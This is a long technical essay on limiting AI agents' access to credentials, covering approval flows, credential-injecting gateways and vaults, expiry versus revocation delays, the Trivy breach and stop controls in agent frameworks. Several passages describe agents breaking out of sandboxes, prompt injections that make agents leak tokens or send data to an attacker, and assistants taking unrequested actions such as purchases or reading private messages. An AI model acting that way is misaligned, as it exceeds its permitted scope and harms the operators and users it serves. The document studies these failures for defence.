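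Over time, an operator can reduce the number of requests that need a person's decision. Google's engineers point out that records of temporary access show where people repeatedly need it, so a team can find ways to reduce those requests. Sometimes a rule can protect a person's decision without the system having to ask that person again. *OpenKedge* includes a rule that stops an agent with a trust score below 0.8 from changing a record that a human operator changed within the past hour.

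### Approving a plan or each action

The manager could approve the agent's whole plan at the start, which avoids repeated interruptions and makes the combined effect easier to judge. For example, three payments may each be within the limit but together exceed the budget, and the manager might miss this if the requests arrived an hour apart.

A fixed plan works poorly when the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. *Trident* notes that fixing the plan before the agent opens the caterer's email would block the attacks the paper describes, but would also keep the agent from finishing the job, because the email determines the work. If the manager instead approves a vague plan, such as "deal with the caterer", the plan restricts the agent very little. Surapani and colleagues prefer to authorize each tool call, when the exact action and its details are known.

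The two methods can work together if the manager approves a plan that leaves some blanks and limits how the broker may fill them, as in *Trident*'s payment template. The agent returns to the manager only when it needs to go outside the plan. In *Trident*, the manager then sees the exact call, with any outside text quoted and labelled, and the approval allows that call once.

The approval must also cover the exact material the agent later uses. If the release manager approves "upload version 2.4.1", a hijacked agent could replace the file before uploading it. Including the file's fingerprint in the approval, as in a signed action contract, would prevent this.

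### When nobody answers

In the systems described above, a request that nobody answers expires without granting access. Google Cloud's requests expire after 24 hours, or at the scheduled start time if the requester booked access in advance. Microsoft also gives approvers 24 hours, and administrators can't change that limit. After it passes, the requester must submit a new request. CIBA's sample request expires after two minutes, but a program can ask for a different limit. An operator could instead approve unanswered low-risk requests automatically after a delay, but an attacker could then submit them while the approvers were asleep.

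How long a request should wait for approval depends on how quickly the facts change. Two minutes suits a customer standing at a till, but a manager may not look at a phone that often. With a 24-hour limit, the manager might approve a refund the next morning, after a colleague has already paid it. The broker should therefore recheck the policy and the relevant facts after the approval arrives and before issuing the credential.

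Appointing several approvers makes a timely answer more likely. In Microsoft's system, the first one to respond decides the request, so an attacker only has to get past the least careful of them. For planned work, Google Cloud lets requesters ask for access up to seven days ahead, so a manager could approve Sunday night's access on Friday afternoon. This doesn't help an agent that only discovers on Sunday night what access it needs. That agent can continue with other parts of the task or pause until someone answers.

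Some actions can't wait until morning. For example, a monitoring agent that finds a server leaking customer records may need to disconnect it at once. The shop should write a narrow rule beforehand that lets the agent disconnect the server but not delete it or read its data. A person should decide whether to reconnect it.

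## The view that the agent should never hold the credential

After a person or a policy approves a request, the broker usually gives a credential to the agent's program. Some designers object to this step because a prompt injection can make the agent send a working credential within its reach to an outsider. They would keep the credential outside the agent's environment and have a gateway add it to each outgoing request, or have a broker carry out the action itself.

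The main attraction of withholding the credential is that the protection doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026, quoted in Willison 2026) argues that credentials can't leak from a sandbox, the closed environment where an agent's code runs, if they never enter it. This holds whether the threat is an attacker, a careless user or a model that finds a "creative" path.

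Anthropic changed one of its own products for this reason. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's service for running customers' agents, in which code written by the model Claude ran in the same container as the access tokens. An attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could then start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. The engineers considered narrowing what the tokens allowed, but that relies on assumptions about what Claude can't do with limited access, which become less safe as models improve. Instead, they moved the tokens to where code in the container couldn't reach them.

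A key can also leak without anyone deceiving the model. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a flaw in Claude Code, since patched, that let a malicious code repository extract API keys before the user had confirmed that they trusted the repository. An agent may also break out of its sandbox and use credentials that nobody meant to give it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports less sandbox-breaking in Anthropic's new model, but an operator can't assume there is none. Moving the intended key to a gateway therefore gives little protection if an old one is still in a file the agent can read.

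### One request through a gateway

Suppose the agent investigating the shop's sales needs last week's delivery notices from a supplier, whose service accepts only a fixed API key. The agent's sandbox can reach the network only through the shop's gateway. The agent's program sends this request, with a meaningless placeholder where the key should be:

```http
GET /v1/deliveries?from=2026-11-23&to=2026-11-29 HTTP/1.1
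Host: api.supplier.example
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER
```

The gateway first identifies the calling agent, for example from a SPIRE certificate. In Anthropic's service, a proxy receives a token associated with the session and uses it to find the right credentials. So the agent's side still holds a kind of credential, but it works only at the gateway and under the gateway's rules. Proof of possession could make a copy of this credential useless.

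The gateway then has to read the request, which is encrypted. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, a vendor's product documentation, describes a proxy that decrypts the traffic using a temporary certificate from the sandbox's own certificate authority. The simplest gateways check only the destination. The shop's gateway also checks the action and its parameters, and lets this agent read up to 31 days of delivery notices. It would refuse a request to place an order with the same supplier.

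Next, the gateway inserts the key. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host machine that checks whether a request matches a known service, then selects which header to write and what value to put there. The proxy overwrites whatever the agent supplied in that header. The supplier receives an ordinary request with the shop's real key, so the supplier doesn't have to change anything.

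The supplier's response also passes through the gateway, which should remove any secrets before the agent receives it. Some services return new tokens, and a badly written one might repeat the request's headers in an error message. The gateway can limit the size of the response too. It can't reliably remove a hostile instruction that someone has written into a delivery notice. Finally, it writes a log entry:

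```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T10:02:11Z",
  "agent": "spiffe://shop.example/sales-agent",
  "task": "ticket-4821",
  "credential": "supplier-api-key, version 7",
  "request": "GET api.supplier.example/v1/deliveries",
  "parameters": {"from": "2026-11-23", "to": "2026-11-29"},
  "rule": "supplier-deliveries-read",
  "decision": "allow",
  "status": 200,
  "responseBytes": 18240
}
```

A gateway decides whether to allow each of an agent's 200 calls, whereas a broker that issues a 15-minute token decides once and isn't consulted again during those calls. Because the gateway can count the calls, it may notice an agent that reads customer records one at a time. It can also cut the agent off at the next request without contacting the supplier. But if the gateway fails, every agent stops immediately, whereas a signed token keeps working until it expires even if the broker fails.

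A gateway also works with services that don't offer short-lived tokens. Even if the supplier's key were five years old and never expired, the agent's access would be temporary. The key in the gateway would still give standing access, though. Where a service does offer short-lived tokens, the gateway can obtain one for itself, so the agent never holds the credential and the credential soon expires.

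### The vaults at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now offer this arrangement to developers who run agents on their platforms. Anthropic introduced it in June 2026, in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, for command-line programs, which usually read their keys from environment variables. The developer stores the key in a vault, and the sandbox's environment variable contains a placeholder. When a request leaves the sandbox for a destination on the developer's list, Anthropic's system replaces the placeholder with the real key.

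Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* also describes how developers can choose which parts of a request may receive the key. Most services expect it in a header. The body is riskier because agents often assemble it from the material they are working on. For example, a hostile document could tell an agent to create a shared page containing the placeholder. If the system replaces placeholders in the body, the real key would end up on the page, and the destination check wouldn't prevent this because the page belongs to an approved service. The system replaces placeholders in both headers and body by default, but developers can restrict replacement to headers. They can also allow every destination, although Anthropic strongly recommends listing the approved ones.

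OpenAI's documentation for its Agents API describes a similar vault with two lists of hosts. The first controls where the sandbox may connect, and the second controls which of those hosts may receive the key. An agent could read a public website without the proxy sending that site the shop's key. Entries on the second list must be exact host names, with no wildcards, and the proxy supplies keys only over encrypted connections.

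A placeholder doesn't work when the program needs the key for a calculation. For the release agent's upload, for example, AWS expects the program to sign each request with its secret key, and a signature made with the placeholder would be invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such keys in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. The shop could write an "upload release" tool that takes a version number, finds the reviewed file and uploads it. The agent couldn't then choose a different file or path.

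Anthropic's system replaces placeholders only in outgoing traffic, so when a program trades a stored secret for a session token, the new token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. Anthropic tells developers to do the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault.

For the code-sharing tool Git, Anthropic's engineers use a repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox, then "wire it into the local git remote" so that later uploads work without the agent handling the token. Git often stores a remote's address, including any token in it, in a plain text file beside the code. The engineers don't explain how their setup prevents the agent from reading that file.

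Neither vault replaces revocation. When a developer deletes a key from OpenAI's vault, the key remains valid at the service that issued it, and sessions already running don't stop. A replacement key takes effect only in a new session. In Anthropic's system, running sessions pick up a changed or deleted key without a restart. A vault also doesn't require its keys to be short-lived. One of Anthropic's sample credentials expires at the end of 2099.

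### A broker that makes the change itself

*Sovereign Execution Broker*, the June 2026 paper that proposed action contracts, separates the agent further from the credential by allowing it only to propose changes to a cloud system. A separate service reviews each proposal and signs a certificate if it approves. This certificate authorizes a single action, unlike a SPIRE certificate, which establishes identity. It contains the contract (the operation, its target and its parameters), a validity period, the policy version, a record of the system's state at the time of approval, a one-time identifier and a number called the revocation epoch.

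In the paper's example, an agent proposes opening port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. The reviewing service approves, but someone takes that part of the network out of use before the agent asks the broker to proceed. The broker compares the live system with the recorded state and refuses. It also checks the signature, the dates and the policy version, and requires the request to match the contract. The broker also refuses if neither the cloud provider nor its own proxy can enforce one of the contract's limits.

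The one-time identifier prevents an agent from using an approval twice. Before obtaining any credential, the broker adds the identifier to a database table that rejects duplicates, so a second request with the same certificate fails even if the first one failed. If the broker can't tell after a crash whether the change happened, it treats the certificate as used and the agent has to apply again.

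To revoke approvals, an operator raises a global counter, and the broker refuses every certificate signed under a lower number. This avoids distributing a list of revoked certificates, but each increase cancels every pending approval, including harmless ones. The broker fetches the counter every five seconds. In the paper's tests, refusals began an average of 2.6 seconds after an increase, and 5.2 seconds at most. If the broker can't fetch the counter, its stored copy expires after five seconds and the broker refuses everything.

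Once a request passes, the broker obtains an AWS credential with a session policy that limits it to the approved action and resource. The credential lasts 900 seconds, although the change takes a fraction of a second. The one-time identifier stops the broker from issuing another credential but doesn't cancel the first, and the counter affects only requests that haven't yet received a credential. The paper assumes that the session policy, labels on the session, the proxy and AWS's access conditions would together prevent misuse of a leaked credential.

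That assumption is safer in some configurations than in others. If AWS can't restrict the session to port 443, the broker's proxy has to check the port. Someone who stole the credential could bypass the proxy by calling AWS directly, and could then open other ports in the same firewall for the rest of the 15 minutes. The operator can prevent this by having AWS accept these sessions only from the broker's network. For Kubernetes, the paper reports tokens lasting 60 seconds, which is puzzling because Kubernetes normally refuses to issue tokens for less than ten minutes.

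The authors tested a prototype against nine kinds of fault, including altered requests, reused certificates and out-of-date policies. The broker blocked all 9,000 cases, 1,000 of each kind. Each fault corresponds to a check they had built in, so the result is good evidence that the checks work but weaker evidence that the broker would stop an inventive attacker. They also crashed the broker 50 times, half of them before it had called the cloud service, and found no duplicate changes. With the strictest setting for changes in the live system, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. Under that setting, even an edited description is a reason to refuse, so some refusals were probably unnecessary.

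The paper includes a proof sketch that an agent can't change the system without a valid certificate. The proof assumes that the cloud provider rejects changes from anyone except the broker, and that no agent has a standing credential of its own. It doesn't cover bad approvals. If the reviewing service approves a harmful change, the broker will make it. The design also covers only changes. Agents keep read-only access to gather evidence, so the broker wouldn't stop an agent from copying what it reads.

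### Delay, encryption and trust

A gateway adds time to every call. In the tables of *Sovereign Execution Broker*, the broker adds a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 to an AWS change, which would take 85 without it. The paper's conclusion gives the added delay for AWS as about 195 milliseconds, probably because the time to obtain an AWS credential is also inconsistent, at 46.7 milliseconds in the tables and 105.2 in the text. Using the longer time raises the added delay from 137 to 195 milliseconds.

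Either delay is small for an agent whose language model takes seconds to choose its next step, but it matters more when the agent runs a script. An extra 137 milliseconds per call would add 23 minutes to 10,000 calls made one after another. Most of that time is spent checking the live system and obtaining a new credential. The broker's other steps take about five milliseconds, so a gateway that only inserts a stored key should be much faster. AWS's limits may be harder to avoid. The prototype could make at most 240 AWS changes a second before AWS began refusing its requests for credentials.

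Encryption causes more practical trouble because, according to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, an ordinary proxy can't read or alter an encrypted request. The operator has to run one that decrypts the traffic, and make the sandbox trust its certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. The operator can redirect their traffic at the network level, but it still needs decrypting. Databases often use their own protocols, which have no web-style header for the proxy to fill in. These work better with the guide's other method, in which the agent calls a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. This avoids decryption, but someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service.

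A gateway that decrypts all traffic can read all of it, including customer records and private email. It also holds many keys, so an intruder who took it over could use them all. Supporters can reply that the alternative, copying those keys into every agent's environment, makes them harder to protect and replace. Operators can also divide the gateway's work among separate components. Project Navi (2026), a company's response to the NIST draft on agent identity, proposes three separate containers for an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner. If the runner holds the keys and the broker makes the decisions, an intruder in the broker wouldn't automatically obtain the keys, but might still be able to order harmful actions.

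The most serious objection is that an agent doesn't need to see a key to misuse it. A hijacked agent can ask the gateway to email the customer list, and the gateway will attach the right credential if its rules allow the message. Checking the destination isn't enough either. Forkast describes an attack in which a malicious file supplied the attacker's key, and Claude used it to send data to the attacker's account through an approved Anthropic address. A gateway that overwrote the agent's header, as Docker's does, would probably have sent the data to the user's own account.

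Stricter rules on parameters can block more of these calls. The shop's gateway could let the agent email only the manager, or read at most 50 customer records per task. These rules would also catch some well-meant mistakes, which are common enough to matter. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates up to 17.1%. But someone has to write the rules correctly, and all the enforcement methods in Rashidi's survey of 39 papers assume that the policy's author is honest.

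## How quickly access ends in practice

The disagreement over whether to rely on expiry or revocation is partly about delays of seconds or minutes. The broker sets a credential's expiry time when it issues the credential, but a revocation takes effect on each server that checks the credential only when the change reaches that server. Large cloud providers run many such servers, and some receive the update later than others. Engineers call this eventual consistency, and outside researchers have measured the resulting delay at Amazon and Google.

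### Deleted keys that still work

Agavriloae, in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, puts Amazon's delay at about four seconds but doesn't give a number of trials. AWS's management interface shows a permission change at once, but the servers that enforce permissions take those few seconds to apply it. An intruder can therefore see an attempt at containment before it takes effect. If an administrator attaches a deny-all rule to a stolen account, a script that checks the account's rules once a second can use permissions that still work to delete the rule before the servers enforce it.

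AWS has closed one version of this gap, in which an intruder used a deleted key to create a new one. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes how a testing tool called notyet gets around the fix. When someone disables its key, the tool uses the seconds before the key stops working to create a role with full permissions, switch to it, and create a new user with a new key. A Sonrai engineer gave the tool administrator credentials and tried nearly a dozen ways to contain it. The standard steps all failed, including removing permissions, disabling keys and revoking role sessions. Revoking sessions failed because AWS does it by adding a dated deny rule, like the one that would cut off the shop's release agent, and the tool removed that rule.

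Scripts that raced the tool sometimes stopped it, but the dependable remedy was a service control policy, which a company can apply to AWS accounts it has grouped into an organisation. An intruder with full permissions in one member account can't remove the policy. Agavriloae recommends applying it first and deleting the keys afterwards. Standalone accounts don't have these policies, and the policies don't restrict the account that manages the organisation. Sonrai sells a product that relies on them, but a company can follow the recommendation without buying it.

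The attack also requires a credential that can change permissions. The release agent's key can only write one file, so a thief who copied it couldn't delete a deny rule or create a role, and would gain about four more seconds of uploading. A narrow scope therefore makes revocation more reliable and limits what the thief can do before it takes effect.

Google's delay is far longer for one common type of key. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials that the security company Aikido ran over two days. In each trial, the researchers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The shortest delay was nearly 8 minutes, the median about 16 and the longest nearly 23. Spot checks a few weeks later showed the same behaviour.

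After a key is deleted, some requests that use it still succeed for a while. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. At a 5% success rate, a thief sending four requests a second would still get through about once every five seconds. In five further trials, with requests sent from three regions at the same time, the median success rate over the whole period was about 49% from the United States and Europe and 22% from Southeast Asia. An operator who tries a deleted key from one place and gets an error can't conclude that it has stopped working everywhere.

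Ten trials are too few to establish the worst case. If later deletions behave like these ten, the next one has a one-in-eleven chance of taking longer than any of them. A thief could also send requests faster than the researchers did. Leon's advice to assume a deletion takes 30 minutes is sensible but leaves a margin of only seven minutes.

Google can evidently revoke other credentials faster. Leon reports delays of about five seconds for service account keys, which programs use to log in to Google Cloud, and about one minute for a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models. The figures are approximate and given without trial counts, but the gap between seconds and a quarter of an hour is too large for this imprecision to matter much.

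Google at first closed the report as "won't fix". Leon understood this to mean that Google considered the delay a known property of the system and not a security issue. Google reopened the report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026, the day after PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows* (2026) publicised the refusal. Google doesn't appear to have announced a finished fix.

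The delay is a particular problem for just-in-time access. If a broker created one of these keys for a five-minute task and deleted it at the end, then with the median delay the key would work for 21 minutes in total, 16 of them after the task.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which a leaked key would be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of being found. Google's service account keys would already meet that target, but its older API keys would miss it by a wide margin. The sixty seconds start only when someone finds the leak, and finding it can take much longer than revoking the key.

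### Expiry and revocation compared

Suppose a thief copies a credential and can't renew it. Let R be the time left before it expires, D the time until someone notices the theft and orders a revocation, and P the time the revocation takes to reach every server. The credential stays useful to the thief for min(R, D + P).

The table shows the result if the thief takes the credential as soon as it is issued and the shop notices ten minutes later. The propagation delays are roughly those Leon measured, though the keys in those tests didn't have five-minute or hour-long lifetimes.

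| Lifetime | Propagation delay | Useful to the thief for | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Any | 5 minutes | Expiry |
| 60 minutes | 5 seconds | 10 minutes 5 seconds | Revocation |
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 11 minutes | Revocation |
| 60 minutes | 16 minutes | 26 minutes | Revocation |
| 60 minutes | 23 minutes | 33 minutes | Revocation |
| 60 minutes | Nobody revokes it | 60 minutes | Expiry |

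The five-minute credential expires before the shop notices the theft, so even instant revocation would add nothing. For the hour-long credential, revocation ends access 27 to 50 minutes early. Cutting the propagation delay from a minute to five seconds hardly matters, because detection takes ten minutes, which is most of the total. A 16-minute delay matters a great deal, because a five-minute credential would expire before revocation took effect even if the shop noticed the theft at once.

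Revocation helps less if the shop sometimes misses a theft. Suppose it misses half of them and a revocation takes one minute to spread. A stolen hour-long credential then stays useful for 35.5 minutes on average, because it lasts 11 minutes when the shop notices the theft and 60 when it doesn't. If better monitoring missed only one theft in ten, the average would fall to about 16 minutes. A five-minute credential limits use to five minutes without any monitoring, but the broker has to handle twelve times as many renewals.

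Owners often miss leaks, or notice them and do nothing. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes a search of 224 million public code repositories. In July 2026 the company tested the credentials it had found against the services that issued them, and 543,699 still worked. Half had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009. The median overstates how long a typical leaked credential lasts, because it excludes those that owners had already revoked. For the credentials that still worked, though, either the detection time in the formula was very long or the owner never acted.

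Even a lifetime of 350 days, without renewal, would have ended all of these credentials before they were tested, because the snapshot of repositories closed on 7 August 2025, nearly a year earlier. GitHub's block on uploads helped less than expiry would have. It stops uploads that contain a credential in a format it recognises, and Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halved the rate at which credentials in those formats reached public code. But 51.8% of the credentials that still worked were in formats the block didn't recognise.

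### How soon thieves use what they steal

A stolen credential will have expired by the next day whether it lasts five minutes or an hour. The choice between these lifetimes matters when thieves act within the hour, and there is little recent evidence on how many do.

A thief who automates the work can act within seconds, as the notyet tool did in Sonrai Security's tests. At that speed, even a five-minute credential would give a thief ample time. But notyet is a testing tool, so its speed doesn't show how many thieves work this fast.

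Some real intruders have been much slower. The Cloudflare intruder waited five days between first logging in and exporting the support cases, and the AWS keys in Google's threat report had probably leaked three years before intruders used them. In both cases, an hour-long credential that the thief couldn't renew would have expired before the damage. A company choosing between five-minute and one-hour lifetimes would need the distribution of these delays for its own kind of credential, and two incidents are too few to establish it.

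### The Trivy compromise

The formula covers a thief who holds one credential. An intruder who takes several keeps access until the last one stops working, so revoking the others is not enough if the owner overlooks one. This happened to Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it automatically in their build jobs, where it may have access to cloud keys and other secrets.

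According to the timeline in Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system in late February 2026 and stole a privileged access token. On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced its credentials, but the replacement was incomplete, and the intruders kept access through credentials that were still valid.

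The intruders used that access on 19 March. At about 17:43 UTC they redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code, so build jobs that requested a version by one of those labels downloaded that code. They also used an automated account to publish an infected version of the main program. The malicious code in the component collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then ran the normal scan, so the jobs appeared to succeed.

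Aqua says it contained the attack about three hours later, but warns that users could have downloaded the malicious component until 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attack began. On 22 March the intruders published more infected versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public, which showed that they had regained access. Microsoft (2026) also attributes the attack to an earlier incident that Aqua had not fully cleaned up. The campaign had reached another security scanner, KICS, by 23 March and LiteLLM, a program for connecting to AI models, by 24 March.

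Replacing credentials one after another is risky while an intruder still has a working one. If the first replacement goes into a store that the intruder can read with the second, still valid credential, the intruder can collect it while the owner believes it is safe. Aqua's timeline doesn't specify which credentials the team missed, so this may not be exactly how the intruders stayed in. A safer order is to stop the automated jobs, block the old identities from obtaining new credentials, revoke every credential those identities could reach, and only then issue replacements. This interrupts releases for a while, which is presumably why teams are tempted to replace credentials gradually.

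The attack on 19 March came eighteen days after the incomplete replacement. Any credential the team overlooked would have expired long before then if it had a one-day lifetime and the intruders couldn't renew it. Aqua has since said it is moving away from long-lived tokens.

### Work that continues after the token ends

Ending a token stops new requests that depend on it, but it may not stop work that another service has already accepted. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to restock a product. The agent reserves 200 units with the supplier and leaves a message in a queue so that a purchasing program can confirm the order overnight. The manager then cancels the request. The agent's platform acknowledges the cancellation, the token service revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. That night, the purchasing program reads the message and confirms the order anyway. A short-lived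 token wouldn't have helped, because the purchasing program doesn't need the agent's token to confirm the order.

This is a version of the counterexample in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026), where a second source of authority also supports the program that reads the queue. For the shop, the second source might be the warehouse, which uses the same purchasing program for its own orders. Shutting the program down would stop the warehouse's orders as well as the manager's, but leaving it running might let the cancelled order go through on the warehouse's authority.

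Zhu and Wang call an original grant of authority, such as the manager's, a root. Their goal is root-scoped quiescence, a state in which one root can't cause any new protected action while work under other roots continues. The operator begins with a cut, a permanent entry in a central ledger that retires the current version of the manager's grant. After that, nobody can issue or extend authority under that version, but the cut alone doesn't stop the message already in the queue.

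Each service that can make an action final therefore installs a fence, which rejects any later action under the retired version. The supplier's fence would block confirmation of the manager's order. If the supplier accepted the order after the cut but before installing the fence, the order stands and the supplier must issue a receipt for it. Work that the warehouse has independently authorized can continue, but the system must record in a single step that the same operation now depends only on the warehouse's grant.

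Messages in transit have to be counted separately, because the queue and the purchasing program might both correctly report that they have nothing waiting while a message is travelling between them. The sending service therefore gives each message an identifier. All messages are accounted for only if every identifier has a matching record that the receiver accepted the message, a fence rejected it or an enforced deadline passed.

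The system then reaches one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and the retired grant can't cause another protected action | Every service has installed its fence and accounted for its messages |
| Not quiescent | Known work or a known message remains open | The restocking message is still in the queue |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The supplier offers no way to check the reservation |

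A timeout never changes either of the last two verdicts to quiescent. This is stricter than ordinary practice, where an operator may assume that a silent agent has stopped.

Zhu and Wang built a local version of the system and ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as they had specified. Some of these cases isolate the effect of the fence. The late action went through in two cases with only a cancellation and in one with a cut but no fence. The system rejected it in two cases with both a cut and a fence, and also after a restart and when a process tried to act on out-of-date information. Six cases ended as quiescent, three as not quiescent and two as indeterminate. The other six were the two cancellation-only cases and four checks of details such as repeated requests and unregistered messages. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers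 had deliberately altered.

These results are good evidence that the code follows the design, but not that the design would work with real providers and queues. The services in the tests were labels inside a local program, with no outside providers involved. The paper's proofs also assume that every route to a protected action passes through a service on the operator's list. The guarantee would not cover a forgotten webhook, an address that starts a job when another program contacts it.

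Many outside services would probably produce an indeterminate verdict today. Zhu and Wang note that MCP and A2A, protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request and don't guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. Even a quiescent verdict wouldn't reverse an order that the supplier had accepted before its fence. The shop could get part of the benefit more simply if the purchasing program checked that the manager's request was still open immediately before confirming the order.

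### Stop controls in agent frameworks

An agent's own software may also keep working after someone tells it to stop. Zhu and Wang cite *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six open-source frameworks (libraries for building agents). Khan's main tests used small fixed programs without a language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each program recorded exactly when each action took place.

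| Failure | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|
| A parallel action runs while the agent waits for approval | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK |
| An action from before the approval runs again afterwards | LangGraph and LangGraph.js |
| An action finishes after the program has reported a cancellation | All six, including CrewAI, under at least one way of running the tool |
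| An action finishes after the program has reported a timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI has no approval step before an action, so the first test didn't apply to it. Its timeout failed differently, reporting the error only after the late action had finished. The OpenAI framework avoided the timeout problem because it didn't allow timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt.

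Of these failures, cancellation is the closest to revocation. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the caller received confirmation of the cancellation. Revoking the tool's credential could still stop the action if the tool hadn't yet contacted the outside service and the service checked the credential on every request. If the service had already accepted the request, revocation would be too late. After cancelling a run and revoking its credentials, an operator should therefore check which requests the services have already accepted.

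The approval failure depends on how the developer arranges the work. If an agent starts two branches at once and one pauses for approval, the frameworks hold that branch but let the other finish. Khan tested this by running 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause went ahead. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A refund that follows its own approval would therefore wait, but one on a parallel branch would go ahead if it were in the same step as the pause.

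Khan then connected real models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen to trigger the problem. An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and DeepSeek's model never produced the risky plan. Whenever a model produced that plan, the action ran before anyone could reject it. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time. Because the three tasks were chosen this way and the models are now old, the results don't show how often the problem occurs in real use. Switching to a newer model wouldn't fix the flaw, though, because it is in LangGraph.

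Public bug reports support some of the findings. Khan identified 13 direct incidents: six concerned repeated work, five parallel approvals and two cancellation. None described an action that ran while a person was deciding. Such actions may be rare, or users may not have noticed them.

Khan's remedy is an external gate that every action must pass through. In the live tests, it held back all the actions that had previously run during the pause and added about a millisecond to each change. Like the gateways that hold credentials for agents, it gives no protection when a tool bypasses it. Khan also tested Temporal, a system that records each step of a long task so the task can resume after a crash. Temporal prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still ran during an approval pause. Cancellation stopped a tool only if the tool regularly checked in.

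### What an operator should measure

An operator can measure the propagation delay by revoking a test credential exactly as staff would in an emergency, then continuing to send requests from several regions until all of them have failed for at least half an hour. After 30 trials, the chance that the next revocation will take longer than any of them is about one in 31. Each type of credential needs its own test, since Google's delays ranged from seconds to 23 minutes. The operator should also repeat the test with a credential that can change permissions, to see whether a script can undo the revocation.

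Measuring detection time requires a drill in which one team copies a credential and uses it as a thief might, while another team does its normal work. The operator should record how long someone takes to order a revocation, and how often nobody does. The missed cases matter most because the copied credential keeps working until it expires.

A further test checks what keeps working after revocation. Before revoking the credential, the tester exchanges it for another token, opens a long-lived connection, schedules a job for an hour later and starts a slow tool call. The operator needs a separate way to stop anything that still works afterwards. They should also measure how long it takes to copy the most valuable data. If an export takes a few minutes, as it did at Cloudflare, the service also needs a narrower scope or a limit on how much anyone can export.

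Suppose the shop's drills typically take ten minutes, revocation spreads in five seconds, and one theft in five goes unnoticed. If its workloads can run on five-minute credentials, revocation would rarely end a thief's access before the credential expired, so the shop should focus on making renewal reliable. If they need credentials that last a day, revocation would end access after about ten minutes in four thefts out of five, but a thief who went unnoticed could keep access for up to 24 hours. The shop would have good reason to improve its monitoring and find out which workloads could use one-hour credentials instead.

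## Whether people and policies catch bad requests

Revoking access within seconds matters less if the broker refuses the bad request in the first place. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began measuring how reliably people and software refuse bad requests. Nearly all of their evidence concerns tool calls, such as a coding agent's request to run a command, rather than requests for credentials.

### How people answer permission prompts

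Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from 93% in its March figures. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were bad. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they evidently read some dialogs, though they may reject a plan just because they want a different one.

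Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

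The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live database to protect. Anthropic also sells auto mode, and it published the study to justify making that mode the default. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused. Still, these limitations would need to have a very large effect to account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

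Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Yan tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight per action. The result isn't directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because participants may have welcomed some of the extra help. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant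 phone the airport to confirm a flight. They approved about a third of the other overreaching actions.

For a second group of 44 participants, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to each person for approval. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, of which participants approved 46%.

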